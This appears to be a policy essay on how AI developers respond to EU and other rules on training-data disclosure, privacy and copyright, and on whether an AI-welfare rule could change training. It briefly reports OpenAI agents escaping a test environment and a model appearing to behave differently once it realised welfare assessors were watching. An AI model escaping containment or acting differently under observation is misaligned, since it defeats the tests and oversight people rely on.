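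In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five public summaries of training content after an exhaustive search that ended on 12 January 2026. Four passed their assessment, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI Initiative, but Microsoft's, for its Phi model, failed. If small teams could publish adequate summaries, cost can hardly explain why the large companies didn't. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that these companies were presumably exploiting the year without enforcement.

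The dates of the later summaries support that suspicion. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, just before enforcement began. GPT-5.2 had been available for more than seven months by then.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has since found 80 summaries. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but lack one, all from companies that signed the code. Meta, DeepSeek and ByteDance did not sign but have published summaries for some of their models. Signing therefore did not reliably predict whether a company published summaries, although the signatories include many of the most prolific developers and the lab calls its list preliminary.

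Meta's case shows most clearly that a company can reject the code and still comply, at least formally, with the law. Meta put its model Muse Spark on the EU market on 8 April 2026, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The second version of the summary followed on 8 July, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026).

Small European developers such as Pleias get the lab's best grades for their summaries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta get a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, which measures whether a rights holder or regulator could act on the information.

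OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is too general for a newspaper to tell whether OpenAI used its articles. It reports more than 10 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text and names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, a collection of web pages. Where the form asks for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as legal resources and document-sharing services.

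OpenAI also writes that its crawler, GPTBot, is designed to respect robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what crawlers should not access. But OpenAI has let websites block GPTBot this way since August 2023, two years before the AI Act's duties applied. Those duties cannot have started the practice, although OpenAI may have been preparing for European rules, and the Act may have helped keep the practice in place.

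### The Commission's first requests

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, order corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

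The Commission said on 1 September that more than thirty companies had received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, said that about ten companies were asked about safety and about twenty about copyright and training data. She said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that more than thirty companies were asked about copyright alone, probably mistaking the total for the copyright figure. It also reports that these companies had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

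On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He was answering a question about OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment, not about copyright. No fine or recall over training data seems to have followed by early December.

The Commission also faces pressure from the US government. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. American developers who dislike the rules on training may hope their government will contest them.

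### xAI's lawsuit in California

California has required similar disclosure since January 2026. Developers of generative AI must publish a high-level summary of their training data, covering twelve categories. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech.

A federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. An appeals court heard the company's challenge to that refusal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

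xAI has nonetheless published European summaries, including one for Grok 4.5. A company can evidently fight disclosure in one market while accepting a version of it in another. The EU's form may be easier to live with if companies can answer it vaguely, or xAI may simply think its case is stronger under the American constitution.

### Orders over personal data

European privacy regulators had intervened in AI training before the AI Act applied. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after explaining its use of data more fully, adding an age check and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their personal data in training.

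The week service resumed in Italy, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep their conversations out of training. Of these cases, this comes closest to a worldwide change in training. The timing suggests that Italy played a part, but OpenAI also had reason to add the setting because business customers were worried about confidentiality. OpenAI did not withdraw or retrain the existing model. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company challenged the fine in court.

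Meta planned to start training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe in June 2024. It paused that month at the request of the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises it for the EU. Meta then revised its notices and made it easier for users to object. After a German court refused to stop it, Meta began using the posts in May 2025, about eleven months later than planned.

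X had already begun using Europeans' posts to train Grok when the Irish regulator took it to court in August 2024. X called the court action unwarranted but agreed to stop using the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, and made that commitment permanent in September. It did not publicly promise to retrain any models already trained on them. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of European posts to train Grok.

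A rule that leads a developer to leave European posts out of training changes the product everywhere if the developer trains one model for the whole world. But the rule protects only Europeans, and Meta went on using the public posts of Americans.

In January 2025 the Garante asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not cover it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. A later case brought by Italy's competition authority ended with commitments on warning users about false answers, which concern the product and not its training. DeepSeek has since published a training summary for its V4 model. The lab gives the summary a D+, but its publication suggests that DeepSeek no longer treats EU rules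 as irrelevant.

### Models kept out of Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence gave companies based in the EU no rights to the multimodal versions, though Europeans could still use products that others built with them. The Chinese company Tencent went further and excluded the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licence for its Hunyuan models.

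These licences changed who could use a model but did not change how the companies trained it. They restrict open models only weakly, because anyone can copy the files once they are online. Neither company avoided EU rules permanently. Meta put Muse Spark on the EU market in 2026, and Tencent has published a training summary for its Hy3 model.

It is hard for outsiders to establish why a company withholds a model. Meta made its announcement a month after it had to pause training on European posts, so uncertainty over personal data was a likely motive. A company may also withhold a product to put pressure on regulators, or because the release was late anyway.

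### Importing a model trained abroad

The English case *Getty Images v Stability AI* came close to testing whether a country can treat an AI model as a banned import because of how its developer made it. Getty, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of using its photographs without permission to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that any of it had taken place in Britain.

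The claimant kept a second claim under a rule against importing infringing copies. The rule can apply to an imported article if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. If a trained model counted as such an article, a developer could not avoid British copyright law by training abroad.

In November 2025 the High Court rejected this claim. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that the rule could cover something intangible, such as a model. But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it does not store or reproduce the photographs it was trained on. Getty won only a narrow point about its trademarks, which had appeared as watermarks in some generated images. She gave Getty permission to appeal on the import question.

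On her reading, a model differs from a sealskin, which is part of the seal, because a model need not contain any of the works its developer copied. A government that wants to exclude models because of how companies trained them would then have to write that rule into law explicitly, as the EU tried to do for copyright in the AI Act's preamble.

### The 2022 forecast

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung predicted in 2022 that companies would probably follow at least parts of the EU's planned AI rules worldwide. They thought this was most likely for large American companies selling what the draft law called high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They also argued that a separate version costs more if a rule affects an early stage of development, because the developer must duplicate all the later stages.

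The main part of this forecast is still untested. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Legislators wrote the current duties on general-purpose models after the forecast appeared.

Developers' response to those duties fits the argument about cost only loosely. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra mentions no separate European model, and training one would be very expensive. But a developer has no reason to train a separate model for a rule that only requires it to describe the data. The Brussels effect here is in information rather than training, because summaries posted on a public website can be read outside Europe at no extra cost.

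The forecast also covered foreign governments copying EU law. California adopted its disclosure law in September 2024, a few weeks after the AI Act entered into force. Its legislators may have followed Europe's example or responded to the same complaints from artists and writers.

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), the legal scholars Marco Almada and Anca Radu argue that the EU's AI Act resembles product-safety law, and that countries copying it could end up with weaker protection of fundamental rights than the EU wants to promote. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* argues that the Act does not extend all of EU copyright law to foreign developers, because its passage on training abroad refers explicitly to the copyright policy, and mainly to opt-outs.

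### Which responses reached training

The table sorts the responses by what the developer did and by what is publicly known about the effect on training.

| Rule or order | Developer's response | Known effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, training summary | Published late, often vaguely | None required |
| AI Act, copyright policy | Most large developers signed the code; Meta and xAI did not accept its copyright chapter | Unknown |
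| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Left for four weeks, then returned with new controls, one of them worldwide | Some data left out of later training |
| Ireland, Meta, 2024 | Delayed | European posts left out for eleven months |
| Ireland, X, 2024 | Contested, then gave way | About three months of European posts left out |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Contested, app withdrawn | None known |
| EU rules, multimodal Llama | Withheld from EU companies | None known |
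| English copyright law, Stable Diffusion | Contested, mostly won | None |
| California, training summary | xAI contested; OpenAI published a broad summary | None required |

Privacy regulators had the clearest effect on training, because their actions led OpenAI, Meta and X to exclude some data. The Italian order against DeepSeek is not known to have had this effect. None of the developers is known to have trained a separate model for Europe. When they treated Europe separately, they usually did so through forms, settings, licences or availability.

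Outsiders can check much of this, such as whether a summary exists, what a licence says and whether an app opens in Italy. They cannot see which pages a developer's crawler skipped or whether a user's objection removed a post from the next training run. Orr says that companies don't disclose how their crawlers choose pages, and that a list of data sources would not explain why a company chose them. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not even say in September 2026 which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

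Regulators can find out more because they can demand documents and evaluate a model themselves. But a model does not come with a reliable record of everything used to make it. A regulator checking whether a company honoured an opt-out must rely largely on the company's logs or on a whistleblower.

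## What the animal cases suggest about pressure on foreign AI training practices

No country appears to refuse AI models because of how developers treated them in training, and no legislature appears to be considering a bill to do so. Such a rule would resemble the EU's bans on seal products and animal-tested cosmetics. One large difference is that seals and rabbits can certainly suffer, whereas nobody knows whether an AI model can. The two bans still give some idea of how foreign developers might respond.

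### What legislators have proposed so far

American state legislators who have considered AI's status have mostly wanted to rule out any claim on its behalf. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood. An Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient for all legal purposes, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, but it had not got past a House committee by March 2026 (Ohio Legislature, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*). Digital Minds Newsletter, a round-up of news about possible AI consciousness, reports that the Missouri Senate passed a bill against AI personhood in May 2026 but that the House killed it after industry objected.

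The sponsors of bills to deny AI personhood are mainly worried about liability. Cody Maynard, who introduced an Oklahoma bill, wants to stop companies from blaming their AI for a car crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). A Missouri bill described in KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) would make the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes. Denying AI personhood would not prevent a developer from changing its training to satisfy a foreign welfare rule.

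The closest proposals to a welfare limit come from philosophers and private campaigners. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that could create artificial experience. The online essay *We should prevent the creation of artificial sentience* calls on governments to at least ban artificial suffering. Both proposals concern whether anyone should create such systems, not which foreign models a country should admit. In Britain, a petition for an "AI dignity act" failed because it was unclear what the government was being asked to do, according to *Form the protection of AI dignity act* on the UK Parliament petitions site.

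Governments also lack people who could run such a rule. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scored 31 jurisdictions on their readiness for the possibility of sentient AI. Britain came first with 49 out of 100, and every jurisdiction scored worse on professional preparedness than on research. Language models produced the initial scores, which reviewers then revised, so small differences between jurisdictions mean little.

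### The dispute over AI welfare

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining). They then shape its behaviour in post-training, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards some responses over others. Most of the practices that welfare researchers question are part of post-training.

Cameron Berg, who founded a non-profit to study AI consciousness, suspects that reinforcement learning may give models good and bad experiences. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to train models to deny being conscious. The researcher Anna Soligo found that Google's Gemma and Gemini models gave distress-like responses far more often than other models when users repeatedly told them they were wrong. A little extra training reduced these responses, but she warned that in more capable models such training might only hide the underlying state. Digital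 Minds Newsletter describes all three claims.

The precautionary case does not depend on believing that today's models are conscious. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that governments should take protective steps once there is credible evidence of a realistic possibility of sentience. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI systems may become conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that institutions should prepare now. Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts when a computer system capable of subjective experience would first exist. The median estimates were a 20% chance by 2030 and 65% by 2100. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* adds that market prices would not reflect harm to such systems, so companies would maximise profit regardless of that harm.

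Others think there is no welfare to protect. Hoel and Aguirre argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. The neuroscientist Anil Seth ties consciousness to living bodies and warns that giving rights to systems that only seem conscious would make them harder to control. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wants developers to remove the appearance of consciousness from their products, although his company would also bear costs if regulators decided that models had welfare. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, reject the assumption that moral status requires sentience. They base moral status on a sense of justice and a conception of the good, but they don't think current systems have either.

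The two camps disagree mainly about how much a society should spend to guard against a small chance of a very large harm, and less about today's models. Sebo said in 2026 that current systems are unlikely to be conscious. Birch thinks it would be a mistake to treat the character a user talks to as having rights. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further than most, arguing that it is reasonable to take seriously the chance that some existing systems have wellbeing. Present evidence may justify research and cheap precautions, but it hardly justifies shutting out a useful model.

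A government might instead rely on its citizens' moral objections, the ground on which the WTO accepted the seal ban. There is little sign of such objections so far. In a survey of 403 Americans reported by Digital Minds Newsletter, AI suffering came last among 16 concerns about AI. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) cites an earlier American poll in which 69% supported banning the development of sentient AI, but only 38% supported legal rights for it. Many people may therefore want to prevent sentient AI for their own safety rather than for the AI's sake.

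### One training run and many copies

A hunter has to kill a seal for every skin he sells, but a developer trains a model once and copies the result to every customer. If training harms the model, the harm is over before the first sale and doesn't grow with the number of customers.

An unconditional ban would have even less effect on AI training than on sealing. Hunters may kill fewer seals when a market stops buying sealskins, but a developer has already trained the model that a market refuses. If that market has a fifth of the developer's customers, the developer can go on selling the model to the rest. The ban can only affect later models, by making the developer train fewer of them or train them differently.

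A conditional ban could have a larger effect on AI training than on sealing, because changing a single training run changes the product for customers everywhere. But the benefit disappears if the developer trains a separate, compliant model for Europe. The developer would still carry out the original run for everyone else, so the practice would continue on the same scale, whereas a sealer who kills humanely for the European market spares those seals a worse death.

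"One run" is also a simplification, because reinforcement learning can involve millions of graded attempts, and a longer run may be worse if these are unpleasant. Use after release is more like the hunt, since every conversation is a new event. In Anthropic's welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, the model occasionally reported sadness about conversations ending, according to Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. Even if such reports reflected real experience, a rule on training practices would not cover how customers use the model.

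### Revenue and a compliant method

As with sealskins and shampoo, the profit at stake in a market limits what a developer will spend to stay there. A sealer with unsold skins can offer them more cheaply in another country. A developer has no unsold stock, because it makes copies on demand, but it can divert the computing capacity it used to serve the lost customers. If chips are scarce, other customers will pay for that capacity, so leaving costs the developer less than the sales it loses.

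The cosmetics ban could affect methods because companies had other ways to show that a product was safe. Sealers also had a better method available, but the EU ban applied whether or not they used it. No AI training method is agreed to be harmless. Rost notes that some philosophers applied a leading theory of consciousness to current AI agents and concluded that the agents may already meet its conditions, while other researchers applied the same theory and reached a more cautious view. A regulator could not certify a training method as harmless on the basis of such disputed findings.

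Legislators could avoid the problem by prohibiting a specific practice, such as training a model to deny that it has experiences. Developers would then know what to do, but the ban might not make any model better off. A different approach would be to identify the training techniques most likely to produce subjective experience and avoid them. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, asked whether developers should do this. Hoel and Aguirre similarly recommend neural networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible. Using such networks would be like replacing the rabbit with a cell culture, but developers would need to know that they work as well as existing ones.

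Testing the finished model could also give misleading results. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that, in one of Anthropic's welfare assessments, measurements of the model's internal states made it look markedly happier once it realised the welfare team was asking. Similarly, a sealer may take more care while a veterinarian is watching. If market access depended on a welfare test, developers would have a reason to train models to pass it, whatever the effect on the models' welfare.

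### Separate versions and other markets

Cosmetics companies could sell the same lipstick in Europe and China by keeping a separate safety file for each. Separate paperwork can't make an AI model comply with a rule about how it was trained. If the rule covered pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the whole training process to make a separate version. If it covered only post-training, the developer could pretrain once and then post-train two versions differently. Most of the disputed practices occur late in training, so a separate version may cost much less than a full training run.

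Legislators would also have to decide whether a compliant model may be trained on text generated by a noncompliant one, since developers often train models on other models' output. If the rule allowed this without limits, a company could use the disputed practice on one model and transfer much of the result to a second, compliant one. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar question in its 2016 ruling on cosmetics that had been tested on animals so they could be sold in other countries.

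Other markets can weaken a rule by accepting the old practice, as Russia did for years with sealskins, or by requiring it, as China did with animal tests. There are early signs that such requirements could arise for AI. Suleyman has called for national laws that would make AI systems dispel the impression that they are sentient. From January 2027, New York will forbid companion chatbots to suggest to children that they have emotions, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. A developer may be able to comply with New York's law by adding a filter or an instruction to the model. But if one country required developers to train models to deny having feelings and another prohibited that training, no single version could satisfy both.

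### Home governments, advance notice and stigma

A home government can resist a foreign rule, as Canada did by challenging the seal ban at the WTO, or make it easier to follow, as Britain and France did by helping their cosmetics companies meet China's conditions. For AI, much would depend on who has to vouch for the training. If a welfare rule required a government certificate, as China's exemption does, American developers might find no authority willing to issue one. A state that had declared AI nonsentient for all legal purposes could hardly certify that a company had treated its AI well. A rule like the cosmetics ban, which lets the company supply its own evidence, would avoid this obstacle but not the risk of retaliation by the US government.

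Advance notice matters more for AI than for sealing, because a hunter can change his method with the next seal, while a developer that learns of a rule after training has already used the practice. The EU gave cosmetics companies about ten years' notice, in which time an AI developer might release many generations of models. If models already on sale were exempt, a long notice period might also lead developers to rush to finish training runs before the deadline.

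Stigma is the least predictable condition. Sealskin is a visible luxury that buyers can easily give up, whereas customers choose an AI model mostly because it is useful, and few worry about its welfare. But business customers can often switch to another supplier, so a single developer could lose sales even if few buyers objected.

AI developers also have a reason to keep quiet about welfare. A cosmetics brand gains from writing "not tested on animals" on the bottle, but an AI company that publishes a welfare assessment, as Anthropic does, tells customers that its product might be able to suffer. A competitor that has never looked into the question can say nothing, so if stigma spread, it could hurt the more careful company first.

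### An invented developer

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has just trained a model that will bring in $10 billion during its one year on sale, a fifth of it from a market that now announces a welfare rule. Running the model costs half the revenue, which leaves a profit of $1 billion in the regulating market and $4 billion elsewhere.

Training a compliant model costs another $400 million. The compliant model is slightly worse, so it earns 2% less wherever the developer sells it. Selling both models adds $200 million in testing, hosting and updates. If the developer leaves the market, it can use the freed computing capacity to earn $200 million from other customers.

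The table gives the remaining profit in billions of dollars. It leaves out the cost of the original run, which is the same in every case.

| Assumption | Retrain once, sell everywhere | Train a second model | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | **4.50** | 4.38 | 4.20 |
| Compliant model earns 10% less, not 2% | 4.10 | **4.30** | 4.20 |
| Compliant run costs $800 million, not $400 million | 4.10 | 3.98 | **4.20** |
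| Developer knows the rule before its original run | **4.90** | 4.38 | 4.20 |

With the original figures, the developer does best by retraining once. Keeping a second model becomes the better choice if the compliant model's weaker performance reduces profit outside the regulating market by more than 5%, because each percentage point of lost profit costs $40 million and keeping two models costs $200 million. The cost of training does not affect the choice between one model and two, because both options need one additional run. But if the compliant run costs more than $700 million, the developer does best by leaving the regulating market.

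Market size matters in the same way. If the regulating market provided less than an eighth of the developer's revenue and everything else stayed in proportion, the developer would leave that market.

If the developer knows the rule in advance, it can use the compliant method in its original run instead of paying for another. Making a second, noncompliant model would then cost an additional $600 million, so the developer would do so only if the compliant model earned over 15% less. If the rule covered only post-training and a second version cost $100 million to finish, that threshold would fall to 7.5%. With notice, the developer would stay in a market that provided as little as 2.5% of its revenue.

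Advance notice also changes what the rule achieves. In the first row, the developer changes its product worldwide, but only after completing the run that the rule was meant to prevent. In the last row, that run never happens. The example ignores the months of sales a developer would lose while retraining. Those losses would make leaving the market or waiting for the next generation more attractive.

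### Whether two cases are enough

The two animal cases cannot support a forecast of whether American or Chinese developers would change how they train AI, because the causes in both cases are disputed. The seal ban probably caused only about a tenth of the decline in the catch, with a wide margin of error. China relaxed its cosmetics testing rules mainly for reasons of its own, so the EU's cosmetics ban is not a sound basis for predicting that a welfare rule would spread worldwide. The EU was also the regulator in both cases, and nobody doubted that the animals could suffer.

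Although the bans' effects are disputed, their legal texts alone show two weaknesses that a legislator drafting a rule on AI could check for. The seal ban did not reward hunters for killing seals more carefully, and companies could obey the cosmetics ban while still paying for animal tests in China.

These conditions are not weighted, so they cannot be used to predict whether a developer would comply with a ban across all its models or make a second model when the market is large but a separate version is cheap. The list may also be incomplete, since neither animal case involved a product that its maker could copy at almost no cost. Developers' responses to privacy and copyright rules are more direct evidence of how these companies behave, but unlike the animal bans, those rules protect people who can complain and sue.

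The most useful missing figure is how much performance a model would lose under a compliant method. Developers could start to measure this by training pairs of small models that differ only in the disputed practice, although the result might not hold for the largest models.
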